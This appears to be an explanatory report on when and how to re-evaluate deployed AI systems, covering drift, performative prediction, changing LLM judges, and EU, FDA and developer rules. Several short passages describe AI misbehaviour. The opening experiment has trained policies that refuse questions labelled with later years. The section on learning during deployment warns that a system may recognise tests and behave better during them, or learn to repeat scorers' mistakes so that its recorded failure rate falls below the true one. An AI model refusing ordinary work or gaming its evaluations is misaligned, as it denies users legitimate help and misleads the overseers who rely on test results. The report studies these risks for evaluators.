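The researchers put a year label, from "Year: 2024" to "Year: 2027", in front of easy multiple-choice questions. Questions for every year came from the same set, so later years were no harder. The researchers wrote sample answers for three policies. Cutoff-2024 answers questions labelled 2024 and refuses later ones, Cutoff-2025 answers questions up to 2025, and Cutoff-2026 answers questions up to 2026. All three refuse questions labelled 2027. Each answer includes the name of its policy, so the researchers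 can see which policy the model is following.

They first fine-tuned a small language model on a mixture of these answers, 80% of them from Cutoff-2024. They then ran two rounds of reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to questions labelled 2025 in the first round and 2026 in the second.

| After | Most common policy | Its share | Accuracy on 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Cutoff-2024 | 78% | 0% |
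| Training on 2025 | Cutoff-2025 | 81% | 0% |
| Training on 2026 | Cutoff-2026 | 96% | 0% |

Each round improved accuracy on the year it covered but left 2027 at zero. A simpler experiment with two labels suggests why. Training on questions with one label raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions with the other label fell from 40% to zero. Training had changed which policy the model followed, but the model had not forgotten the answers.

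The experiment provides little evidence about real drift. The researchers had built all three policies to refuse tasks labelled 2027, so the result shows only that training on earlier years did not remove that behavior. Real tasks seldom carry such explicit labels, and nobody knows how often ordinary training produces policies that depend on the date. The two-label result held for a model with 27 billion parameters, and when two different sets of questions replaced the labels. However, Barzdukas and colleagues had trouble combining such variations. They suggest giving models fewer clues about the date. The retailer can only partly do this, because refund decisions depend on dates.

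The result is still a warning for Christiano's argument. If a model refuses one particular year's questions, retraining early in that year limits the loss. But a model that has learned to refuse anything newer than its last update fails on every new task, however often the operator retrains it, so the total loss grows in proportion to T instead of √T.

### When a system changes its own tasks

A prediction can change the outcome it predicts. If a bank expects an applicant to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes this with a map from each model θ to the distribution D(θ) that results from using it. An evaluator who tests a new model on old records is sampling from the distribution that resulted from using the old model.

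Many operators respond by retraining on the latest data, but the new model changes the distribution again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the distribution changes little enough when the model changes and the loss function is smooth and sufficiently curved. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. For instance, the assistant might warn that Friday deliveries will be late. Customers choose other days, so Friday's parcels arrive on time. The retrained assistant drops the warning, customers choose Friday again, and deliveries are late.

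Even a stable model need not have the lowest possible error. One of the paper's examples, about a biased coin, also applies to borrowers. Suppose that if a bank predicts a 50% chance of default for everyone, 70% of one group and 30% of another default. Raising or lowering a group's prediction by one percentage point moves its true default rate a quarter of a point in the same direction. Repeated retraining settles at predictions of 76.7% and 23.3%, which match the actual default rates. But predicting 90% and 10% gives the lowest mean squared error, 0.170 instead of 0.179, even though the true rates are then 80% and 20%. The error falls because the exaggerated predictions make borrowers' behaviour easier to predict. A system may therefore score better because it has changed people's behaviour rather than because it has learned more about them.

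The theory assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution, which rules out outside changes such as a new returns policy. So as long as the deployed model is unchanged, there is no further drift, and a fresh sample of its work also supports claims about later weeks. Each retraining starts the problem again. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of later work, describes variants that slow retraining to prevent large jumps.

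Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) study how feedback affects the coverage of prediction sets in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*. If an analyst sets the margin with data from one model's distribution and uses it under another's, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. They assume that this distance is at most L times the difference between the models. If L is below 1, coverage close to the target is achievable at the stable point, but the amount of data needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − L)², which is about 4 at L = 0.5 and 100 at L = 0.9.

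If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee coverage at the stable point in every such environment unless its sets include all possible answers. The proof uses two environments whose data look almost the same under any given model. Outcomes always run slightly above the prediction in one and slightly below it in the other, so repeated retraining drives the two to opposite extremes. This limit applies to the point where retraining will end up, but for a model already in use, fresh data from its own distribution still give valid coverage.

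### Systems that learn during deployment

A system may also change itself as it works. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that an evaluation at release no longer holds once a model's weights change in use. Its example is a coding assistant that learns from users' reactions. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so the assistant gradually learns to comply when they object. After some months, the refusal tests from before release no longer describe its behaviour. The post concedes that this kind of learning has not reached frontier models at scale and may still be far off.

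For such a system, the failure set changes from F_t to F_{t+1} while the tasks drift. The failure rate can then rise by at most

r_{t+1} − r_t ≤ d(μ_{t+1}, μ_t) + μ_t(F_{t+1} \ F_t).

The last term is the share of this week's tasks that the old version handles correctly but the new one fails. If the operator assumes that each term is at most 0.2 percentage points a week, the retailer's bound of 3.58% stays below 5% for three weeks instead of seven.

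With weekly updates, the operator can estimate the last term by running the old and new versions on stored tasks before the new one goes live. If the assistant updates itself after every conversation, there is no time for this. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes "drift bounds", which would trigger a new evaluation once a model has moved too far from its tested state. Such a bound would have to limit changes in behaviour rather than in weights, since a small change in the weights may alter many answers.

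### Which guarantees survive feedback

A bound from a fresh random sample remains valid under both kinds of feedback. The operator draws the sample from a week that is over, so the assistant's effects on its customers or itself can't change the answers in the log. Weekly bounds with a shrinking error allowance still hold simultaneously, and the betting test still limits false alarms, because neither requires the weeks or tasks to be independent.

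The long-run coverage guarantee of Gibbs and Candès holds for every sequence of tasks, even one that reacts to the ranges the assistant quotes. Regret bounds also remain valid, but they compare versions of the assistant on the same tasks, which is less useful when the version in use affects which tasks arrive. Suppose a generous version attracts doubtful refund requests, and the operator finds that a stricter version handles those same requests badly. The generous version looks better, although most of those requests would never have arrived if the retailer had used only the strict one. Christiano avoids this problem by including later consequences in the loss for each decision, but an operator cannot determine that loss from the log.

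Forecasts remain valid only if the assumed drift limit or declared family of distributions covers the changes that the assistant itself causes. Records from before the assistant's release contain no evidence of how customers will react to it.

A system that learns could also learn to recognise tests and behave better during them. If the operator chooses the sample only after the assistant has answered, the assistant cannot tell which tasks will be scored. But if the scores are also used to train the assistant, it may learn to repeat the scorers' mistakes, and the recorded failure rate will then fall below the true one.

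## How often to re-evaluate a deployed system

The retailer's operator can use a fresh random sample to learn about the week it came from, but has to decide when to pay for the next one. Operators who wait too long act on outdated results, while those who evaluate too often spend more than the evaluations are worth.

In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) study this trade-off using data from Zara, a voice-and-video agent that conducts job interviews for the recruiting firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, the firm's reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches. Their checklist covered nine kinds of problem, such as slow replies and frozen video.

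Esposito is micro1's chief economist, according to Tech Policy Press' profile *Mark Esposito* and the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government's page *Professor Mark Esposito*. micro1's page for Zara also includes a testimonial from him. The working paper's finding that the agent improved therefore needs an independent check.

### The cost of waiting

Zhang and Esposito model the agent's reliability as a random walk. Each week it changes by a random amount with a mean of zero and a variance of q. Nobody can observe it directly, but each evaluation measures it with some sampling noise.

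Let P be the variance of the operator's error just after an evaluation. After s weeks the variance has grown to P + qs, so its average over an interval of h weeks is P + qh/2. Suppose that acting on an estimate that is wrong by d loses κd² a week. The expected loss is then κ times the variance. If each evaluation costs c, the total cost per week is

c/h + κ(P + qh/2).

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. If P does not depend on h, setting the derivative to zero gives c/h² = κq/2, and the best interval is

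h* = √(2c/(κq)).

Suppose an evaluation costs $2,000 and κq is $1,000 per week squared, so that each week of waiting adds $1,000 to the weekly loss. The best interval is then √4 = 2 weeks. The table leaves out κP, which is the same in every row.

| Weeks between evaluations | Evaluation cost per week | Loss from drift per week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $500 | $2,500 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
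| 4 | $500 | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| 8 | $250 | $4,000 | $4,250 |

Testing twice or half as often as the optimum raises this total by only 25%, so a rough estimate of q is still useful. Slow scoring can cost more. If results arrive a week late, the operator acts on information that is a week older, which adds $1,000 a week regardless of the testing interval. In a typical batch, half of Zara's reviews took more than about seven days.

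The formula is approximate. It assumes that the loss grows with the square of the error, that the operator can make repairs of any size, and that κ and q stay constant over time. It also uses only average losses, so it suits wrong refunds better than revealed addresses.

Sampling noise must also be small compared with the drift between evaluations, but the retailer's is larger than the drift. With 400 tasks and a failure rate of 2%, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, while a random walk with a weekly standard deviation of 0.2 points typically moves 0.28 points in two weeks. The operator therefore has to combine several batches to get a good estimate, so P depends on how recent the earlier batches are. With the same c and κq as in the table, Zhang and Esposito's full formula gives a best interval of about one week instead of two.

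Unlike the drift limit that gave the retailer seven weeks of cover, a random walk has no largest possible step, but its typical movement grows only with the square root of time. If the weekly standard deviation is 0.2 points, the standard deviation after seven weeks is 0.53 points, whereas a drift limit of 0.2 points per week allows a change of up to 1.4 points.

### How the interviewing agent moved

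Zhang and Esposito combined the nine checklist scores into an index and measured its changes in standard deviations of individual interview scores. During the study, micro1 logged three deploys (releases of new code or models to the live service). The index changed most around the 12 April deploy, rising by 0.20 standard deviations.

Most of the movement happened between deploys. Across all gaps between batches, the estimated standard deviation of weekly movement was 0.075. When Zhang and Esposito excluded the three gaps that contained a deploy, the estimate was 0.086, with a 95% range from 0.041 to 0.180. Between deploys, someone may have changed settings that the log does not cover, the supplier may have updated a model without renaming it, or the mix of candidates may have changed.

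The estimate of 0.086 implies that a result becomes outdated in about five weeks if the firm stops testing and releases nothing new. The drift variance reaches that of a 0.20 change after 0.20²/0.086², or 5.4 weeks, and the error already present after the last evaluation shortens this slightly. The 95% range is 1 to 21 weeks because 14 batches are too few to estimate a variance precisely.

After five weeks, the firm could no longer tell whether a change as large as its biggest deploy effect had happened. This is different from the best interval, which Zhang and Esposito do not calculate because they did not know the full cost of a batch or the loss from uncertainty. They report reviewers' pay of $7,806 a month, or about $3,600 a fortnight. If that were the whole cost of a batch, the firm's roughly fortnightly schedule would be optimal under the simple formula at a κq of about $1,800 per week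 squared. The best interval also depends on the rate of drift, which is uncertain. If two weeks is best at a weekly movement of 0.086, the best interval is about four weeks at 0.041 and one week at 0.180.

The random-walk model fits the index poorly because the index moved in a few steps. The largest was a rise of 0.34 between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the last deploy. When Zhang and Esposito also allowed a jump of any size in late May, the estimated drift in the remaining gaps between batches was zero, although the data could not exclude a weekly movement of up to 0.151.

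Jumps of 0.34 in either direction, occurring about once every 16 weeks, would have the same weekly variance as the random walk. But after five weeks there would be a 73% chance that nothing had changed; otherwise, there would have been at least one large jump. The formula for h* uses only the variance, so it can still serve as a rough guide to the interval. But it is misleading about a typical month, in which the old result is either as accurate as when it was measured or badly wrong.

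Around the April deploy, the index improved, but the estimated share of interviews with a critical failure, such as lost data or a dropped session, rose by 4.7 percentage points. That share was 2.8% in March, 6.3% in May and 2.5% in August. A fault in the recording software may have caused some of these failures, but the difference from the index is a reason to choose the testing interval for severe failures separately.

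### When the judge changes

Until 21 May, one reviewer, A, scored every interview. After that, a second reviewer, B, scored about half of each batch. B's scores on the index were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's for the same batches. By 10 August B was scoring 43% of the interviews, which lowered the batch average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34 standard deviations. This hid most of the agent's improvement. The raw trend was 0.002 standard deviations a month, compared with 0.102 after adjusting for the reviewers.

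The adjustment works because the reviewers overlapped. Within a batch, both scored the same version of the agent in the same period, so the difference between their averages shows how differently they score. The change in A's scores from one batch to the next shows how much the agent changed. If no reviewer covers the whole period, a chain of overlaps is enough, such as A and B sharing one batch and B and C sharing a later one.

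The interviews given to each reviewer must be equally difficult on average, and the gap between the reviewers must stay constant. The gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 over nine shared batches, so it was only roughly constant. But A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, show a similar trend of 0.124 a month. Neither method would have detected A and B becoming more lenient at the same rate. To detect that, a firm could mix some old recordings into each new batch and check whether their scores change.

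The operator has to estimate the difference in strictness between A and B separately for each kind of score, rather than apply a single correction. B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A about slow replies but only 0.13 stricter about the structure of the conversation. B was more lenient about critical failures, flagging 2.0% of interviews while A flagged 5.0%.

Language models that act as judges also need to be re-evaluated when their version changes, since a new version is in effect a new reviewer. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade the same 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The average score shifted by between 19 and 133 points in all five comparisons of an older model with a newer one. The largest shift was a 133-point drop when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced 4.5.

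Sunkavalli then tested an anchor set, a fixed group of essays that both versions grade. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but the fifth, a 19-point shift, required about 100. Calibrating each version with 100 human-graded essays removed the false 133-point decline on average, with a typical error of 6.6 points. The study's registered plan did not include these tests.

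Calibration corrects the average but leaves many individual verdicts wrong. With a pass mark of 600, one strict judge failed 56% of all essays even though human graders had passed them. After calibration, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

The operator has to run the old and new judges side by side while both are available. A provider withdrew one of Sunkavalli's judges in the middle of the study. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) points out that providers also change hosted models without giving them a new version number. The operator should therefore re-score the anchor set regularly, even if the judge's name stays the same.

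A newer judge is not necessarily a better one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports 18 comparisons between neighbouring models in two families, and only two showed a reliable gain in accuracy. Asking the same judge several times did not help much either, because it tended to repeat its mistakes. On one difficult test, a small model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with a majority of five.

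Calibration can also go wrong when the operator compares two versions of the assistant. Suppose the old version fails 5% of tasks and the judge catches every failure. The new version fails 6%, but it writes more persuasively and the judge catches only half of its failures. If the operator checks the judge only on the old version, the judge will seem to need no correction, and the new version will appear to fail only 3% of tasks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real test data. The operator therefore needs some human scores for each version.

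### Calendars, change logs and alarms

The simplest schedule is to re-evaluate at fixed intervals close to h*. Zhang and Esposito trace this reasoning to Acheson Duncan's 1956 work on the economics of control charts, which factories use to judge from regular samples whether a process needs attention. Researchers in that tradition model the process as jumping instead of drifting, which suits Zara's index better.

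Suppose harmful jumps occur at an average rate of ν a week, and each costs M a week until an evaluation detects it. If detection is certain and jumps are rare, a jump goes undetected for half an interval on average. The weekly cost is then c/h + νMh/2, and the best interval is √(2c/(νM)), the same formula as before with νM in place of κq. With one jump every 16 weeks, a loss of $16,000 a week and a cost of $2,000 per evaluation, the best interval is again two weeks. If each evaluation has only a 50% chance of detecting the jump, the average delay triples to 1.5 intervals, and the best interval falls to about eight days.

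Evaluating in batches makes sense mainly because each evaluation has fixed costs, such as updating the answer key and briefing reviewers. If the operator paid only for each scored task, the best schedule under the random-walk model would spread the same number of tasks as evenly as possible, for instance 200 every week instead of 400 every fortnight.

A second approach is to re-evaluate after every known change. The operator knows when a new version, a new returns policy or a launch in another country is coming, and can often test the assistant before the change takes effect. This takes few resources, but it depends on a complete record of changes. If micro1 had tested only after deploys, it would not have found the step in late May until after the deploy in mid-July.

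The third approach is to wait for an alarm. Rahman and Tabassum's alarm-based policy for credit scoring retrained the model once in nine years. They assigned a cost of 5 units to each retraining and 1 to each adjustment of the predicted probabilities, which gave totals of 12 for this policy and 45 for yearly retraining. But the alarm used each year's repayment records, so the policy reduced how often the model was retrained, not how often it was evaluated. The two policies' uncertainty ranges for how much performance fluctuated from year to year also overlapped.

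The rule first measures how much the inputs have changed, and if the change is small, it does nothing, however high the error rate. This is a weakness for refunds, because the rule would miss a new returns policy that leaves customers' messages unchanged.

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) presents a method that decides when to retrain by weighing the cost of retraining against the cost of future mistakes. The method has to forecast how the current model and its replacement will perform, so it needs an assumption about future drift.

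The three approaches work best together. The operator sets a maximum gap between scheduled evaluations, and re-evaluates sooner if there is a known change or an alarm.

### Findings that nobody can act on

An evaluation has no value for an operator's decisions if every possible result leads to the same action. Zhang and Esposito illustrate this with an agent that has two suspected faults. Only one is real, each is equally likely to be the real one, and it causes a loss of 10 unless repaired. Repairing either costs 1. A team that can make only one repair expects to gain 4 by guessing and 9 if it knows which fault is real, so the information is worth 5. If the team can make both repairs, it gains 8 without the information, which is then worth only 1. If it can make neither, the information is worth nothing.

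Repairs may have been the bottleneck for Zara. Findings arrived about every two weeks, but production changed only three times in five months, and the change log contains no references to evaluation findings. The firm may instead have preferred to bundle its releases. Because every part of the service was evaluated, Zhang and Esposito could not tell whether the evaluations caused the improvement.

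Besides repairing the assistant, the retailer can switch it off, go back to an earlier version or send refund requests to staff. If it has the authority and the staff to do one of these within a day, a weekly evaluation can prevent losses that would otherwise continue until the next quarterly release. More frequent testing mostly adds to the cost if the retailer cannot act before the next quarter, unless several results together improve the decision it makes then.

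### Renewing the test set

A fresh weekly sample automatically reflects changes in what customers ask. To compare versions of the assistant, the operator also needs a stored set of tasks, which becomes outdated as customers ask new questions. If the operator replaces the whole set, a change in the score may come from the tasks or from the assistant.

The remedy is again overlap, which here means running the same version on both the old and new task sets. Suppose the current version fails 4% of the 400 old tasks and 7% of the 400 new ones, with the same judge. The new set is about 3 percentage points harder for this version. If the next version fails 5% of the new set, it has improved by 2 points, even though 5% is higher than the old 4%.

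The estimated difference between the sets has a standard error of 1.6 points. If the operator renews the set four times and links each new set only to the previous one, the standard error grows to about 3.2 points. Replacing a quarter of the tasks at a time avoids the problem for neighbouring versions of the system, because both can attempt the 300 tasks that remain. For comparisons over longer periods, the operator can keep a small core of tasks unchanged and out of the training data.

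A constant correction may not suit every version. On two of Sunkavalli's four sets of English essays, the judges were stricter with better essays, so adding the same number of points to every score would not have corrected for their strictness. Similarly, a new version may have improved only on the kinds of task the new set added. The operator can check by comparing results separately for order questions and refund requests.

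After a policy change, the operator should also re-score the old version's stored answers with the updated answer key, so that the same rule applies to both versions.

The checklist itself can become outdated. While micro1 was testing changes to Zara before release, reviewers noticed a problem that the checklist scores didn't reflect. Their overall impression, which they gave in response to a general question at the end of the form, fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, but the nine checklist scores barely changed.

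### What to record with each result

Test results from different periods are comparable only if the operator knows how each one was produced. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about self-driving cars. US crash reports help regulators find problems, but they do not include the distance each company's cars have driven. A company with more cars on the road will report more crashes even if its cars are equally safe.

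Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a statement of what must be true before someone uses operational data to compare systems. It defines the ability in question, the number of opportunities to fail, the users and conditions, how events enter the data, and who controls the data and chooses the comparison. The proposal is conceptual, and they have not tested it.

For the retailer, a useful record includes the dates, the number of conversations and how the operator drew the sample. It describes the customers by country, language and channel, and includes the share of refund requests and the returns policy in force. It also lists the versions of the assistant, its instructions, its tools and the judge, along with the number of tasks that nobody could score.

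Support tickets about Zara show why the number of opportunities matters. Between May and September, tickets per interview fell by about 7% a month. The total number of tickets about interviews still rose by about 4% a month because the number of interviews was growing faster, so the total alone would have suggested a slight decline in quality.

The study's scored recordings also did not identify the job or the candidate. Other company data show that software jobs rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and that the share of applicants who came through referrals fell from 79% for jobs posted in April to 44% for those posted in August. Without the identifiers, Zhang and Esposito could not determine how much of the agent's apparent improvement came from interviewing different people.

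## What laws and developers' policies require after release

The testing interval that is cheapest for an operator may be too long for the people its system affects. If a lender's model wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant bears much of the loss, so a lender that counts only its own losses will test too rarely. Some laws and some AI developers' published safety policies set rules for when someone must review a system again.

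A rule can require a new evaluation on a set date, after a change to the system, after a change in its use, or after an incident. Many current rules require one when the system changes. But a lender's applicants can change while its model stays the same, and few rules require a new evaluation in that case.

### The EU's duty to monitor

The EU's AI Act sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Article 72 requires the provider of such a system (the firm that puts it on the market) to monitor it after release. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, providers must collect and analyse data on how these systems perform "throughout their lifetime". The data must allow providers to evaluate whether the systems still meet the Act's requirements, and the monitoring must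 be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

The duty in Article 72 applies even if neither the system nor its purpose has changed, so it comes close to the continued testing that some statisticians recommend. But the article sets no interval and does not mention random samples or error probabilities. The provider of a lender's system could score a random sample of decisions every month and compute a valid bound for each month. It could also collect complaints, which are performance data but not a random sample.

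The data may come from deployers, the organisations that use the system, or from other sources, but providers may find them hard to get. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, drew on three workshops and 87 papers. According to one of those papers, activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. Another found that developers of general-purpose models don't know how customers use the models unless a deployer tells them. Article 72 also exempts sensitive operational data held by police and other law-enforcement deployers.

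The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and made the duty more flexible. The Commission had been due to impose a common template for monitoring plans, but the Omnibus removed its power to do so, partly to let providers tailor monitoring to their own organisation. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

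### What applies in December 2026

The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026. It kept the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026, except for provisions with their own dates, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The Omnibus did not postpone Article 72, so the duty to monitor has formally applied since August.

The duty has little practical effect so far. The Omnibus did postpone the sections that define high-risk systems and set the requirements a provider is supposed to check. They apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as lending and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. So in December 2026, a provider will still have no binding high-risk requirements to evaluate its system against.

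The Act will apply to systems released before those dates only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs", although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For example, if a firm releases a credit-scoring model in November 2027 and never redesigns it, Article 72 will not require the firm to monitor the model, even though applicants in 2035 may be very different from those the firm tested it on. The firm may also go on selling new copies. The Omnibus's stated reason for the exemption is to give providers more time and clarity, but the exemption covers the systems whose evaluations are oldest.

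### When a changed system counts as new

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the system needs a new assessment "in the event of a substantial modification".

Under *Recital 128*, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, a system needs a new assessment if its intended purpose changes or if another change may affect its compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. A provider that starts selling its credit model as a way to screen tenants would need a new assessment. If a recession changes who applies for loans, this rule does not require one, because the model and its purpose stay the same. Monitoring under Article 72 might still show that the model no longer meets the Act's requirements.

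It is less clear which software updates count as substantial. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on this in June 2026. For most uses listed in Annex III, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body, so the Act relies on the provider both to recognise a substantial modification and to judge the modified system.

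Article 43 makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release. Changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. The exception suits a credit model that may move its approval threshold between two values, since the provider can test the whole range before release. It suits open-ended learning much less well, because nobody can list the resulting versions in advance. Even for the credit model, the tests before release used past applicants, so they do not show how any threshold would work for later applicants.

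Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them, and to investigate them. This helps with failures that someone can recognise one at a time. But as a paper cited by Rao and colleagues points out, a harm may be spread over thousands of people and invisible in any single case. If a lender's rate of wrong rejections rises from 2% to 4%, each rejected applicant sees only one refusal, so perhaps nobody will report an incident.

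### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices that use AI. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to include a predetermined change control plan in its application, so that changes made under the plan don't need a new application. If every retraining required one, manufacturers would have a reason to leave outdated models in use. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should describe the planned modifications, include a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

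Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application if it follows the protocol. A change outside the plan needs a new application if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

For example, the manufacturer of a system that predicts sepsis might plan to retrain it on records from more hospitals, and to release a new version only if it detects at least 90% of cases in a test. If the test passes an inadequate version 5% of the time, and the manufacturer tries ten inadequate versions on separate samples, the probability that at least one passes is about 40%. A sound protocol would limit the number of attempts or divide the permitted error among them, as with the weekly bounds, and require recent test cases.

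A plan of this kind allows a manufacturer to update a device, but it does not in itself require a new evaluation when the patients change and the device stays the same. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a further assessment. The request created no new requirements.

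### General-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models that may pose large-scale risks. Under this chapter, each developer writes a safety framework that sets out how it will assess and limit those risks.

*Transparency, copyright, security*, by the law firm Kennedys, summarises the duties to reassess. Developers run "lighter-touch model evaluations at trigger points" throughout a model's life. They also review the framework if they have reasonable grounds to believe that its adequacy "has been or will be materially undermined", and in any case at least every 12 months after the model's release. The yearly review concerns the framework, so a developer could complete it without testing the model on any new tasks.

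Under the chapter, developers should also update their report on their most capable models at least every six months. They may skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances (such as its access to tools) have not changed. That exception saves work when the risk comes from what a model can do, but it also applies when users start asking an unchanged model for different things. The developer then has to notice the change in use on its own.

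From October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing severe risks, required a new comprehensive assessment of a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort that also counts better methods) or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic counted the six months in calendar time because it had no better measure of how much the improvements added. It had extended the limit from three months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The version that replaced this policy in February 2026 instead provides for reports on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months.

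OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version covers new, more capable models and significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing one, such as releasing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it. Such a change requires a new assessment if it means the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI knows when these changes happen because it makes them itself, but users' requests can change gradually without OpenAI knowing.

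Illinois SB 315 requires independent audits every year from 2028. The auditor does not have to wait for the developer to notice a problem, but can detect drift only by examining recent use.

### Fixed dates and flexible triggers

The rules differ most when a system stays the same and only its tasks change.

| Rule | What happens if only the tasks change | Who has to notice the change |
|---|---|---|
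| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Monitoring continues, with no set date for an evaluation | Provider |
| EU AI Act, Article 43 | No new assessment, unless the intended purpose changes | Provider |
| EU code of practice | Review of the framework within 12 months, or sooner if its adequacy is in doubt | Developer, for an early review |
| FDA change control plan | Nothing, unless the plan provides for it | Manufacturer |
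| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Nothing, unless OpenAI changes how it deploys the model | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's policy (2026) | Next risk report within six months | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | Next yearly audit | Nobody |

With a fixed date, a review takes place even if the firm has seen no problem or would rather not look for one. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops mentioned competitive pressure, the cost of monitoring and the lack of incentives to report incidents. One asked how anyone could trust a company's internal compliance monitoring given so many compliance failures.

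But the dates in these rules are so far apart that an evaluation can cover the time between them only if drift is slow. The retailer's assistant is probably not subject to any of these rules, but its figures illustrate the problem. Its upper bound of 3.58% is 1.42 percentage points below the 5% limit. The evaluation therefore covers a full year only if the failure rate rises by no more than 0.027 points a week, and six months only if it rises by no more than 0.055. At the earlier drift limit of 0.2 points a week, it covers seven weeks.

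A sudden change can also cause many errors between yearly reviews. The shorter return period raised the assistant's failure rate from 2% to about 4%. At 20,000 tasks a week, that means about 400 more wrong answers a week. If the change is equally likely to come at any time of year, the assistant will give about 10,400 additional wrong answers on average before the next yearly evaluation.

The case for flexibility is that systems differ in how fast their tasks change and how much harm a failure does. Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that the right measurements depend heavily on how a system is used, which makes standard monitoring tools hard to build. AI also develops so quickly that a standard written today may be out of date within a year. The report's unanswered questions include "What is the right cadence for monitoring?" and which criteria should trigger a re-evaluation.

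Some participants wanted performance baselines, with "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. The betting test provides such a threshold. A provider could commit in its Article 72 monitoring plan to score a random sample of decisions each week, bet against the claim that the failure rate is within its limit, and start a full evaluation when the test's wealth reaches 20. Each provider could still choose a limit and a sample size that suit its system, but it could no longer decide after seeing the results whether they were bad enough to act on.
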